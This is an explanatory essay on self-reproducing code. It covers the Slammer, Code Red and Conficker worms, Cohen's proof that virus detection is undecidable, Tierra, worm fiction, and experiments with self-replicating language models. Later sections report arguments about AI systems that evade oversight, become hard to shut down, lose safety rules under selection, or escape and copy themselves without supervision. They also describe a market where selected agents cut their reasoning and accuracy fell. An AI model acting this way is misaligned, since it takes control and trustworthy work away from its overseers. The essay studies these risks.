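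Slammer spread so fast because the whole worm was only 376 bytes long and fitted into a single network message. Code Red had to contact a machine and wait for an answer before sending itself, whereas Slammer could send copies without waiting. Early in the outbreak, each infected host sent an average of about 4,000 copies a second to random addresses. Roughly one in 57,000 of the Internet's 4.3 billion or so possible addresses belonged to a vulnerable host, so each worm would have found one about every 14 seconds. The formula then gives a doubling time of about ten seconds, close to the measured figure.

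At this pace, Slammer would have reached 90% of its hosts in less than three minutes, but it took longer because it clogged the network. After about three minutes, the infected machines were together sending more than 55 million copies a second, and many connections could carry no more. That is about 730 copies a second for each of 75,000 hosts, less than a fifth of the early average. Newly infected machines added little to the total because they competed with those already infected for the same connections.

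The congestion delayed Slammer by minutes, but people needed much longer to respond. Many sites began blocking its messages within an hour, which Moore and colleagues considered quick. The blocks relieved the networks but did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. However, a researcher had found the flaw the previous July, and Microsoft had released a patch before the flaw became public. As with Code Red, the patch existed before the worm did, but people were slow to install it.

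Moore and colleagues concluded that networks needed to detect and stop worms automatically. But automatic blocking can also stop legitimate traffic. Slammer was easy to block because it used a channel that carried little other important traffic. If it had used the channel for web pages, blocking that channel could have done more harm than the worm did.

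## Why copies are hard to detect and remove

When network operators blocked Slammer's messages, the worm kept running on the machines it had already infected. To get rid of a worm, people have to find its copies as well as slow their spread. Suppose a cleanup has a 99.9% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others. If there are 1,000 copies, the chance of finding them all is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If there are 10,000, it is about 1 in 22,000.

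The premise that nobody can recall every copy is therefore plausible for any large outbreak, but it is frightening only if the remaining copies can still spread.

### The tapeworm in *The Shockwave Rider*

John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) features a program that nobody can remove without destroying the network it runs on. In the book's early 21st-century United States, every telephone connects to a national computer network, and each person has one code that serves as "their identity, credit and everything else", as the novelist Jo Walton writes in Reactor's *The Net Before the Net* (2013). People fear that an enemy will get their code cancelled. Companies and a government entangled with organised crime keep their secrets on the network, while ordinary citizens have almost no privacy.

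Nick Haflinger was a pupil at Tarnover, a secret government institution for gifted children. He ran away after learning that its researchers produced deformed children in genetic experiments and disposed of them. He stole a code meant for privileged people who want to avoid surveillance, and with it he can type himself a new identity on any telephone.

Self-reproducing programs are common on this network. Brunner calls them tapeworms, after the parasite with a head and a long chain of segments. An enemy of Haflinger releases one that moves to another part of the network whenever someone enters Haflinger's credit code. *Full record for worm n*, a dictionary file on the word's earliest uses, includes Brunner's remark that killing such a worm could take days and sometimes weeks. Haflinger sends a second worm to destroy the first.

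A tougher worm protects Hearing Aid, a telephone service whose volunteers listen to anyone who calls and never repeat what they hear. The worm keeps the government from monitoring the calls, and if anyone attacks it, it scrambles traffic across the network. This threat protects the worm only while officials are unwilling to accept the disruption. Haflinger notices that they are making enormous backups, which would let them restore everything after an outage. He writes a replacement that they can't remove without dismantling the network.

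Government agents eventually capture Haflinger, but his interrogator changes sides and helps him escape. He then releases his last and largest worm. The worm at Hearing Aid stays dormant until someone tampers with it, whereas the new one reproduces by itself and adds data as it spreads. Spare copies of its segments are stored elsewhere on the network. If someone disables a segment, the worm divides and sends a duplicate head to collect the spares and put them back. To kill it, officials would have to eliminate every set of parts before any surviving set could restore the rest, and even Haflinger doesn't know where they all are. He describes the worm as "indefinitely self-perpetuating so long as the net exists". *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982), a paper on real worms, opens with the passage containing that description. Shutting down the whole network would stop the worm, but people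 need the network to pay for things, make calls and prove who they are.

Haflinger uses the worm to publish the government's secrets, including the experiments on children, corporate bribes and the crimes of senior officials. The people most affected by a crime receive the details directly. Built-in limits keep the worm from growing large enough to clog the network. The government orders a nuclear strike on the town that runs Hearing Aid, and Haflinger breaks into the military's computers just in time to call it off. The book ends with a national vote on two propositions, one to abolish poverty and hunger and one to stop people profiting from information that others can't get. EBSCO's *The Shockwave Rider by John Brunner* contrasts this hopeful ending with Brunner's other dystopias.

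In this novel, the uncontrollable program is the remedy for a corrupt society. Haflinger needs a worm that officials can't remove, because it exposes their crimes. Brunner told the Los Angeles Times in 1988 that computers should be making everyone better informed, but that governments and companies were using them to keep information to themselves.

But nobody else can remove the worm either. Even if the voters reject both propositions, the secrets will still be public. Haflinger admits that he no longer knows exactly what the worm contains. The story ends well because his intentions are good and the limits he wrote happen to work. A real population could not check his intentions or the limits in advance.

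### Creeper and Reaper

Programmers had written one program to hunt another before Brunner's novel appeared. In 1971 Bob Thomas, of the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote the hunted program, Creeper, for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet. Creeper started printing a file, stopped, connected to another computer with the same operating system, moved there with its files, and started running again. It also displayed the message "I'M THE CREEPER : CATCH ME IF YOU CAN".

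*The Conquering Worm*, an essay on the history of such programs, explains that Thomas wrote Creeper to learn how software could move around a network to use its resources better, for instance by going to the machine that held the data instead of having the data sent. Creeper deleted its old copy after each move, so only one existed at a time. Thomas's colleague Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version that sometimes left copies behind. He also wrote Reaper, a program whose sole purpose, according to OSNews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper*, was to move through the network looking for copies of Creeper and logging them out.

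Creeper was easy for Reaper to find and remove. At most 28 machines on the ARPANET ran the operating system Creeper needed, and their operators were collaborators who had given permission. Creeper also displayed a message on the screen identifying itself, and Tomlinson knew exactly what he was looking for.

Without those advantages, using one worm to remove another is much riskier. Security researchers sometimes call a worm that removes other worms a nematode, after the roundworms that farmers use against pests. *The Conquering Worm* notes that they generally consider it unethical to release one, because it enters machines uninvited, just as its target does. It can also do the same kind of damage. In August 2003 someone released Welchia, a worm that deleted the Blaster worm from Windows computers and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Its search for machines to repair produced so much traffic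 that it disrupted networks.

### The night the Xerox worm ran out of control

John Shoch and Jon Hupp borrowed the word "worm" from Brunner for a program meant to do useful work. Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center had more than 100 Alto computers on one local network. *Worms and Distributed Computations* (Cox, 2008) explains that an Alto had enough memory for only one program at a time, so people tended to close their programs before going home. Overnight, the idle machines ran a memory test.

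A worm was made up of segments, each of which was a copy of the program on a different machine. To add a segment, an existing one went through these steps:

1. It asked one machine after another whether it was idle, until the memory test on one of them answered yes.
2. It asked that machine to restart and load a program over the network.
3. It supplied its own program as the one to load.

The segments regularly sent each other status reports. If one stopped reporting, the others treated it as dead, and one of them looked for a replacement machine.

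This worm could not break into machines, because a program could not force an Alto to restart over the network. A user could reclaim a machine at any time by restarting it. Shoch and Hupp also left out the software needed to write to a local disk, so the worm could not damage anyone's files.

One evening Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines, and the next morning they found that dozens of Altos around the building had crashed. When someone restarted the memory test on one of them, the worm soon took over the machine and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that one copy had been corrupted on its way between machines and could no longer start properly. Each new segment crashed immediately, which left the worm still short of segments, so its repair rule made it try another machine.

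Nobody could tell which machines still held a working segment, and some of the machines were in locked rooms. Shoch and Hupp had worried about something like this and had built in an emergency stop. They used a separate program to send a message that made every segment stop, whatever else it was doing. The worm stopped at once, leaving "100 dead machines scattered around the building".

The emergency stop worked because the surviving segments still contained the instructions for obeying it. If the corruption had affected those instructions, Shoch and Hupp would have had to find keys to the locked rooms. Someone who wants a worm to survive would leave such instructions out.

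A worm could also grow too large without any corruption. Suppose a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable, and someone disconnects the equipment in the middle. Each segment stops receiving reports from the other and replaces it. When the connection comes back, there are two worms instead of one. Shoch and Hupp reduced such problems by having the segments exchange more information, and by making a segment shut itself down if it kept failing to receive reports. They also wrote a "worm watcher" to monitor the network and shrink or stop any worm that grew past a limit. After that, the worms ran without trouble until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

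The computer maker DEC had an accident similar to Xerox's, according to the programmer Paul Winalski. He recalled that in 1980 he took down the company's internal engineering network, about 100 machines, with a worm (message quoted on a mailing list by Dan C., 2019).

### Cohen's proof that no detector is perfect

Shoch and Hupp knew what their worm looked like, but someone checking unfamiliar software has to decide whether a program is a virus without knowing what to look for. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can identify viruses correctly every time.

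Suppose that a perfect detector, D, exists. Give D the text of any program, and it always finishes and answers correctly, either "virus" or "harmless". Now write a program that contains D. Cohen named it CV, for contradictory virus:

```
program CV:
    if D(CV) = "harmless": infect another program
    otherwise: do nothing
```

CV can obtain its own text by reading its own file, or by the method that the 31-character Python program uses. There are only two possible answers:

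- If D answers "harmless", CV infects another program, so it is a virus and D is wrong.
- If D answers "virus", CV does nothing, so it is harmless and D is wrong.

The detector D can't be right about CV, so no detector can be perfect. Improving D doesn't help, because someone can write a new CV that uses the improved version.

Evans reaches the same conclusion in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose an instruction to infect a file is added to the end of any program P. The combined program infects the file only if P finishes, so a perfect virus detector could also determine whether P finishes, which Turing proved impossible. P might itself infect files before it reaches the end, so Evans first alters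 P to write only to temporary copies of files.

Cohen thought that a detector that watches what a program does would run into the same problem as one that examines the program's text. A compiler, which his definition of a virus covers, reproduces only when someone gives it the right text. To predict whether it will reproduce, the detector has to examine that text.

3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) pairs Cohen's result with a later proof that undetectable viruses exist. Cohen's proof needs a new program to defeat each detector, while the later one uses a single virus that changes as it spreads. That virus can have a descendant containing any detector that someone might use against it. No detector can recognise every form of the virus without also raising false alarms.

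### What practical detectors do

Cohen's proof shows that every detector makes at least one mistake, but it doesn't show that the mistakes are common or serious. For example, if D answers "virus" for CV, it raises a false alarm about a program that then does nothing, and losing that program would affect few users.

Evans points out that a detector can catch every virus by labeling every program a virus, or avoid all false alarms by labeling every program harmless. Companies that sell detectors choose something in between. The choice is difficult because harmless files vastly outnumber viruses. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless file in 10,000, an office with a million files will get about 100 false alarms, and its staff may start to ignore them.

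Evans also notes that the proofs assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a limited number of possible states, so in principle a detector could simulate a program until it finished or repeated a state. This is impractical because even 16 kilobytes of memory have 2^131,072 possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

Interfering with a program is more promising than predicting what it will do. A security program can let a suspicious program run on temporary copies of files, or stop it when it tries to alter another program. Evans sees no theoretical reason why this couldn't work perfectly. But deciding which actions to forbid is hard, because installers and updates also need to alter programs.

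Known viruses are much easier to find. Cohen gave the example of a virus that writes 1234567 on the first line of each program it infects, so that it won't infect the same program twice. A defender can refuse to run any program that starts with that line. The virus's author can then change the number to 123456, and the defender has to notice the change and respond. Cohen concluded that any particular virus can be detected by some method, but no method can detect them all. He expected viruses and defences to coexist, with each defence working against only some viruses and each virus against only some defences.

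Detectors can also look for unusual behaviour, such as a program that alters many others in a short time. An attacker who learns the limit can keep the virus below it, but Cohen still saw some benefit because the virus then has to spread more slowly. *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2004) replaced the yes-or-no question with an assessment of a program's risk, which a computer can always complete for a large class of programs.

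The only sure ways to contain self-reproducing code severely restrict how people can use their computers. In his 1987 paper, Cohen identified three conditions that together let a virus spread through a whole system: users share information, they can pass on what they receive, and their computers can run that information as a program. Removing any one condition contains the virus, so a machine that can only display files can't spread one. But people who write software need to run new programs, and people who never share can't use anyone else's work. Cohen found that isolation was the only policy anyone could prove safe. Similarly, the officials in Brunner's novel could be sure of killing the worm only by giving up the network.

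### Cleaning up while a worm is spreading

Infected machines can reinfect one that has just been cleaned, as happened with Code Red. Cohen warned that this could become "infinite tail chasing" unless the removal spread faster than the virus or some users temporarily lost service. He suggested isolating a few users at a time so that the rest could keep working. Another method, crude but effective, was to delete every file written after the virus arrived, including legitimate work.

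Adding removal to the formula for the spread of a worm shows how fast a cleanup has to be. Let r be the fraction of copies that people remove per unit of time, so that an average copy lasts for 1/r. Then:

change in copies per unit of time = b × I × (1 − I/N) − r × I

When the worm is still rare, the number of copies falls only if the removal rate, r, is greater than the infection rate, b. Each copy of Code Red initially infected 1.8 new hosts an hour, so people would have had to remove the average copy within 33 minutes. For Slammer, which doubled every 8.5 seconds, they would have had about 12 seconds.

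If people remove copies without fixing the flaw, the infected share of vulnerable hosts levels off at 1 − r/b, where r is the removal rate and b is the infection rate. New infections then balance removals. If every owner had cleared Code Red by restarting once a day, about 98% of vulnerable machines would still have been infected at any given time.

Patching works better because a patched machine is no longer a host. If owners patch a fraction p of the machines, each copy infects only b × (1 − p) new hosts per unit of time, and the worm dies out once that rate falls below r. With Code Red's initial contact rate and copies that last a day, owners would have to patch about 98% of machines. If they could find and remove the average copy within an hour, patching 44% would be enough. An outbreak can therefore end before anyone has tracked down every copy, as long as the remaining copies disappear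 faster than they spread.

This calculation treats all machines alike, but some get no attention. An infected computer in a storeroom or a neglected factory system can run for years without a patch or even a restart. The Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008, the month after Microsoft released a patch, and still infected millions of computers, according to *The Conquering Worm*.

Conficker's creators planned to control it through the web. Every day, each copy used the date to generate a list of 250 web addresses and checked them for new instructions. Security researchers worked out the same lists and registered the addresses first. The creators then released a version that chose from 50,000 addresses a day, and the researchers organised an international effort to block those too.

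This made it much harder for the worm's authors to send instructions, but it didn't remove the worm from infected computers. Hundreds of thousands still had it a decade later. Researchers could see many of them checking in at the registered addresses, but cleaning them remotely would have meant running software on other people's computers without permission, as Welchia had done.

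## Copies that change and evolve

Conficker became harder to block during its outbreak because its authors rewrote it. Code can also change by accident, with no author involved. If an accident makes one copy spread better than the others, and its descendants inherit the change, they will gradually outnumber the rest. This is natural selection, and in 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions:

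- variation: individuals differ from each other;
- inheritance: offspring tend to resemble their parents;
- differing rates of reproduction: some variants leave more offspring than others.

Most self-reproducing code fails the first condition. Every copy of Slammer, for example, was identical. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases of selection for this reason. Other code varies without evolving. The damaged copy of the Xerox worm differed from the original, but it crashed before it could reproduce. Some viruses scramble their code in every copy to avoid detection, but the scrambling routine usually stays the same, so the changes don't build up over generations.

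People fear selection because it favours whatever spreads, regardless of what the author intended. Cohen's benign virus, for example, asks the user's permission before it compresses a program. If half of all users refuse, and a copying error removes the question from one copy in a million, the damaged version spreads to twice as many programs as the original in each round of copying. After 20 rounds it is as common as the original, because 2^20 is about a million, and it will soon be on most computers even though nobody wrote a virus that ignores users.

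### Lem's flies and Watts's wildlife

Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964) imagines the same process running for millions of years. The crew of the spaceship Invincible search a desert planet for a missing sister ship and find its crew dead. The ship's biologist guesses that robots from an alien ship were stranded there long ago and went on repairing and reproducing themselves. The large, intelligent robots needed a lot of energy, and on land they lost out to metal "flies" that run on sunlight. A single fly can do almost nothing, but when threatened, the flies gather in clouds and produce magnetic fields that wipe the memories of people and machines. The Invincible's most powerful war machine can't defeat them, and the crew eventually leave.

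The more intelligent machines on Lem's planet lost because they needed more resources to run. Large AI models have the same disadvantage against small worms, though it matters less where energy and hardware are plentiful.

In *Maelstrom* (2001) by Peter Watts, a marine biologist by training, viruses and other programs have reproduced and mutated on the Internet for so long that people call them wildlife, and they clog the network. Some of them happen to carry text about Lenie Clarke, a woman who is spreading a deadly microbe across North America. Messages about her get through where others don't, so these programs multiply and turn her into a legend, without understanding the text they carry. Watts makes the general fear of evolving code specific by imagining how selection can favor whatever people pay attention to, including things that harm them.

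### Barricelli's numbers

In 1953, the Norwegian-Italian mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli tried to produce evolution in a real computer. He worked at night on the machine von Neumann's group had built in Princeton. Taylor and Dorin consider him one of the founders of artificial life, the study of lifelike systems that people build, although many researchers in the field had barely heard of him.

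Barricelli filled a ring of 512 memory cells with whole numbers. In each generation, a number copied itself a distance set by its value, so a 5 made a copy five places to the right and a −3 made one three places to the left. When different numbers landed on the same cell, a rule determined what appeared there, which could be a new number. Before long, Barricelli found groups of numbers that reproduced only as a group. Some groups could repair damage, and others were parasites that needed a different group to multiply. But often a single pattern filled the ring and nothing new appeared, so Barricelli had to vary the rules from one region to another to keep the evolution going.

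### Tierra and its parasites

The best-known experiment came almost four decades later. Thomas Ray, a biologist who studied rainforest vines, was a graduate student at Harvard when a stranger in a cafeteria mentioned that programs could copy themselves. *The artificial life lesson* quotes his reaction: "add mutation, and a new tree of life could emerge". Around 1990 he wrote Tierra, a simulated computer with roughly 30 kinds of instruction, where programs competed for memory and processing time. The programs could not spread to real computers because they ran only on the simulated one.

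Ray wrote a single ancestor program of 80 instructions (Ray, 1995). It located its own beginning and end, requested a block of memory, copied itself there and released the copy as a separate program, then repeated the process endlessly. Forty-eight of the instructions did nothing when they ran, but served in groups of four as labels so that the program could find its own parts. Tierra introduced random errors, and when memory filled up it deleted programs, generally the oldest first.

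Shorter programs take less time to copy, so they soon appeared. The University of Delaware's magazine, Messenger, reported that the smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. The largest had more than 23,000 instructions.

A parasite of 45 instructions, too short to contain the copying routine, searched nearby memory for another program's routine and ran that. Parasites multiplied faster than their hosts until they became so common that there were too few hosts left to use. The two populations rose and fell in cycles, like those of foxes and rabbits. Some hosts then became immune. Others evolved into hyper-parasites, which took over a parasite's processing time to copy themselves. After hyper-parasites had driven out the parasites, some programs evolved that could reproduce only in groups. Ray reports that cheats then invaded these groups.

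Ray programmed the ancestor only to copy itself. Parasites succeeded because they could exploit the copying routines of nearby programs, which would also be possible in many other populations of self-reproducing code. Tierra is therefore good evidence that selection can produce harmful behaviour that no one designed. It is weaker evidence about the Internet, because Ray designed Tierra's instructions to tolerate random changes, which usually break ordinary programs.

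Dan Simmons used Tierra as the origin of the villains in his Hyperion novels, a society of AIs called the TechnoCore that manipulates human civilisation while appearing to serve it. *The Rise of Endymion* (1997) traces the AIs' ancestry to Ray's programs and attributes their character to those programs' parasitism. The AIs are parasites too, secretly using human brains for computation. Real parasites can evolve to do less harm, so parasitic ancestry alone wouldn't determine how the AIs behave.

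### Perfect copies

In Mamoru Oshii's film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), a program known as the Puppet Master, which a government ministry created for espionage, now considers itself a living being. Major Kusanagi, a police officer with an artificial body, asks why it doesn't simply copy itself. It answers that copies are all the same, so a single virus could destroy every one of them, and that life survives through variety. It persuades her to merge with it, and they become a new individual distinct from both.

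The Puppet Master is right that identical copies share every weakness. Code Red and Slammer each depended on one flaw, and a patch for that flaw worked against every copy. But most changes to working code are harmful. Hintze (2026) investigated this trade-off in *Self-Replicating Language Models* by asking how a language model could reproduce and whether any of those ways would let it evolve.

| How the model reproduces | Source of changes | Result |
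|---|---|---|
| It copies its weights | None | Exact copies, so no evolution |
| It writes a program that trains a new model | Errors in writing the program | Very small models evolved |
| It writes a program that copies its weights and alters some | Random changes to the weights | Populations died out, stopped changing or improved slightly |
| It trains a new model on text that it produces | Errors in the text | The offspring learned only part of what the parent knew |
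| It copies its weights and trains the copy further on inherited text | Changes to the text | Not tested |

In the second method, the phrase "Let there be life!" prompts the model to write out a program of 1,791 bytes. When the program runs, it trains a new model from scratch to write out the same program. The program has the same two uses as von Neumann's tape. Hintze followed one lineage for three generations. Each model produced 20 offspring programs, of which 14 or 15 were exact copies and the rest no longer worked. A version with extra comments, which Python ignores, could survive some errors. In one case "ever" became "evs.", and all 20 offspring of that mutant inherited the mistake.

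To see whether selection could improve copying, Hintze designed a poor copier that reproduced itself exactly only 5.5% of the time. A population of 100 descended from it. Each model was allowed the same amount of computation, and whatever its own training didn't use went towards offspring. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. Two accidental deletions explained the improvement. One made the model wider, and the other made it learn faster. All 88 models that still worked in the last generation carried both.

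An earlier run failed because it rewarded fast reproduction without checking that the offspring worked. One mutant was extremely fast because it barely trained its model. It took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17, but its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

Hintze also selected one lineage for its performance at a simple game, where a controller must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The lineage played perfectly after 107 steps. Parts of a program that didn't affect selection deteriorated. One lineage started with 100 correct facts, but after 300 steps it answered only 84 of the questions about them correctly. A safety rule that didn't help a program reproduce would presumably decay in the same way.

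In the third method, altering the weights, each model wrote a program that copied its weights and changed a few at random, so the program controlled its own rate of change. At the highest rate, most populations died out because broken copies accumulated. Twelve survived because they stopped changing. In nearly every working program in these populations, the characters `#0` had appeared in the middle of the line that altered the weights. This turned the rest of the line into a comment, so the program made exact copies. Programs with this change took over because none of their offspring were broken.

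Selection also lowers mutation rates in living things, but it can't bring them to zero, because accurate copying takes extra resources and chance affects which variants survive. A program can reach zero by deleting one instruction. It then copies itself perfectly but can no longer adapt. Hintze tried to prevent this by not letting models reproduce if they were identical to their parents, and all 80 populations in that experiment died out. A lineage that stops changing may still be dangerous, as Slammer was, but it can't evolve to get past a new defence.

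Hintze tested the fourth method, teaching, on a real model, Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest available. After about two days on a powerful rented processor, its offspring could reproduce the program well but had recovered only about a third of the parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Making 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. Five flagship models could write a working self-reproducing program when Hintze asked, but the smallest model that did so was 45 times as large as Qwen3-0.6B.

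### Hendrycks's argument

Most AI systems don't reproduce by any of these methods, because companies build and copy them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that selection would act on them anyway. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. His argument has four steps:

1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. There are many of them and they differ, developers base new ones on old ones, and people copy some more than others.
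2. Competition pushes companies and armed forces to adopt whatever works best and to supervise it less.
3. Selection usually favours selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that increases an individual's own reproduction at the expense of others.
4. AI generations can be far shorter than human ones, so AI systems will adapt faster than people can.

He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably have little regard for human interests. They don't need selfish motives for this, any more than a liver fluke does. He compares, for example, an agent that must never break the law with one that only has to avoid getting caught. The second has more options, so it should do better and attract more imitators. He also compares an AI that is easy to turn off with one that a business can't operate without. People will turn off the first more often, even if neither system tries to survive.

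Hendrycks supports the first step with the Price equation, a general description of how traits spread. When offspring inherit a trait exactly, the equation reduces to:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average number of copies. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose half of all agents obey the law (z = 0) and leave one copy each, while the other half break it when they can (z = 1) and leave three. The covariance is 0.5 and the average is 2, so the share of lawbreakers rises by 0.25, from 50% to 75%.

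The equation is correct, but the argument depends on which agents will leave more copies, and the equation doesn't show that. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticized Hendrycks for reaching an extreme conclusion without the kind of model that biologists and economists routinely use. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) begins to supply such a model, and assumes that people will at first decide which AI lineages receive computing power.

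Exact copying seems to be a serious problem for the first step because, as Boudry and Friederich point out, evolution needs copying that is accurate but not perfect. The machinery that copies DNA gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong before repair, whereas software can check each copy and discard any with an error. Hendrycks can reply that his argument never relied on copying errors, since developers change their models deliberately, users adapt them, and a new model only has to resemble an older one. This answer works, but it makes people the source of the changes, and they usually also choose which changes to keep.

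### Who does the selecting

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they note that dog breeding does too. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. AI companies similarly choose which systems to release, and they have reasons to reject disobedient ones. Selfishness is expected only when nobody controls reproduction. Boudry and Friederich therefore think Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, but draws conclusions that apply only to selection without a breeder. They add that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since people also breed fighting dogs, and that AI systems could become very dangerous if they escaped and copied themselves without supervision.

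One experiment suggests that breeders can also get something they didn't ask for. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up groups of 20 AI agents that answered arithmetic questions. All the agents used the same model and differed only in their written instructions. Each began with 1,000 units of money, and those that went bankrupt were replaced by new agents, whose instructions were altered versions of a successful agent's. A separate instance of the model wrote the alterations without information about what the market rewarded.

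One market fined agents for wrong answers, and over 25 rounds their accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Another market paid 100 units for any answer and charged one unit for each token (roughly a short word) that an agent wrote. At the start, agents wrote about 309 tokens per question, so a typical agent lost about 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. By the end, they wrote 160 tokens per question, their accuracy had fallen to 10%, and their instructions included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". Right and wrong answers earned the same amount, but agents that wrote less also reasoned less.

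The agents couldn't have been scheming, because nobody told them the rules or how well they had done. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random, accuracy didn't fall, so the alterations alone can't explain the drop. But a customer who checked the answers would be unlikely to keep paying for agents that are wrong nine times out of ten, so the result is most worrying for work that customers can't or don't check.

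*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that people can judge a complex AI only by how it behaves in tests, which can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Two of the three are evolutionary biologists, and they had earlier warned that AI systems might soon evolve outside human control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their argument that anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, which makes the process more like an ecosystem than a farm, and answers that medieval crops had thousands of independent breeders and still evolved to suit people. That answer seems right as long as each copy needs a person to choose it, but it no longer applies once the copies spread by themselves.

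In that case, trying to remove them could make matters worse. Müller and colleagues compare this to using antibiotics, because any measure that kills most copies but not all leaves the ones best able to avoid it. Boudry agrees, but expects a long contest between attackers and defenders that neither side wins. He describes computer viruses and worms as a "decades-long natural experiment" that has not come close to destroying civilisation. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as his own paper with Friederich notes, most computer viruses don't vary. Their history therefore mainly shows how well defenders cope with code that improves only when people change it.

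### Why evolved code has stayed simple

No experiment has produced anything like the TechnoCore. *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter* (2021) says that evolution in Tierra "eventually peters out". Tierra's programs evolved ingenious ways to copy themselves and exploit each other, but they never became more capable in any broader sense. Barricelli's numbers also stalled, and Hintze's best controller could play only one small game. Researchers have tried for decades to build a system in which complexity keeps growing, without clear success.

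AI agents may avoid this limit because they don't have to evolve their abilities from nothing. In the arithmetic market, the model could already calculate and follow instructions, and selection only had to change how it used those abilities. A language model also wrote each change in sensible English, rather than introducing random typing errors. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) finds that evolution can be much faster than under ordinary selection when agents generate and choose their own variants and learning works well. But an agent that chooses its own changes is no longer evolving blindly. Its behaviour would depend on the criteria it used to choose them, so there is less reason to expect it to become selfish in the way Hendrycks describes.

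Simple code can also do a lot of damage, as Slammer did with 376 bytes. Hintze considers the evolution of large, capable models unlikely for now, but thinks someone could already select a tiny self-reproducing model for its ability to exploit a security weakness instead of its ability to catch blocks. Hintze's models ran in a sealed environment with no network access.

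## When worms stop the systems an economy runs on

Slammer did nothing except send out copies of itself, but the traffic kept customers from using most of Bank of America's 13,000 cash machines and forced emergency dispatchers near Seattle to work on paper. Both services recovered quickly. When a worm only stops payments or production, losses grow by the hour but stop soon after the machines restart. Destroyed records can make a stoppage much longer, because a company can't easily resume business without knowing what it owes or what its customers have ordered.

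### Three imagined collapses

In Theodore Roszak's novel *Bugs* (1981), a little girl named Daphne can make what she imagines real. When a scientist publicly admits that a government supercomputer still has some bugs in it, she pictures insects. According to Kirkus Reviews (1981), her bugs are as solid as marble, travel electronically to data banks everywhere, and chew up wires and microchips. They also bite, workers become afraid to use the computers, and large parts of civilisation collapse.

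The bugs are creatures rather than code, but they spread through connections as a worm does. Roszak was right that fear can stop work in places the infestation hasn't reached. During the Morris worm outbreak, many sites shut down their own mail as a precaution. *The worm that invades computers*, a 1981 column in the Christian Science Monitor, described the publisher's announcement of *Bugs* as disturbingly plausible, because airlines, banks and the newspaper itself already depended on networks. The column's real example was the Xerox worm, which it described as destroying any programs it found running, although the worm took over only idle machines.

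Stanisław Lem's *Peace on Earth*, published in Polish in 1987, begins with a disarmament treaty. Governments move the arms race to the Moon, where, according to Kirkus Reviews (1994), tiny self-replicating weapons evolve and compete in secret. The governments expect a permanent stalemate. To find out what has happened there, they send the astronaut Ijon Tichy, who returns with a brain injury and unknowingly brings back lunar dust produced by that evolution. The dust multiplies and shuts down Earth's computers, and the information stored on them is lost.

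The dust harms no one directly. TV Tropes' *Peace on Earth* notes that it reproduces only to a limited extent and doesn't affect living things or older technology. Selection on the Moon makes this believable, because robots built to kill people had no one to kill there and lost out, while anything that could disable another machine had an advantage. Lem also made the dust small deliberately. In Robohub's *Peace on Earth (1987)* (2022), the roboticist Robin Murphy explains that Lem expected machines to evolve from large to small, the opposite of living things, until a robot was a swarm of simple parts. She adds that he doesn't explain how such a swarm would get power and communicate.

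People in *Peace on Earth* could in principle fall back on paper, but that isn't an option in Lem's earlier novel *Memoirs Found in a Bathtub*, where a bacterium decomposes paper and everything written on it, according to Culture.pl.

The Cyberpunk role-playing games combine the two disasters. In their future history, a hacker named Rache Bartmoss arranges for destructive programs to enter the Net, the games' version of the Internet, around the time of his death. Details of this event, the DataKrash, vary by edition. According to Screen Rant, Bartmoss designed the programs to publish companies' secrets, but they corrupted data instead and infected more than 78% of the Net within a few months. In the 2005 edition, according to GameLuster, the DataKrash virus swaps the labels on files and creates altered versions in countless combinations. The corporation Arasaka then releases a microbe that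 eats paper, so that only Arasaka will have reliable records. It keeps them in a database with no outside connection, until raiders accidentally set off the nuclear charge protecting the database. The survivors aren't sure what year it is, and they give documents a "veracity index".

Altered records are harder to repair than missing ones. The owner of a missing file can see that it's gone and restore it from a backup, but an altered file looks normal, so people keep using it and copy it into new backups. By the time someone notices, nobody may know which backup was the last good one. The usual precaution is to keep old backups that no program can overwrite. In the 2005 story, hardly anyone outside Arasaka seems to have kept them.

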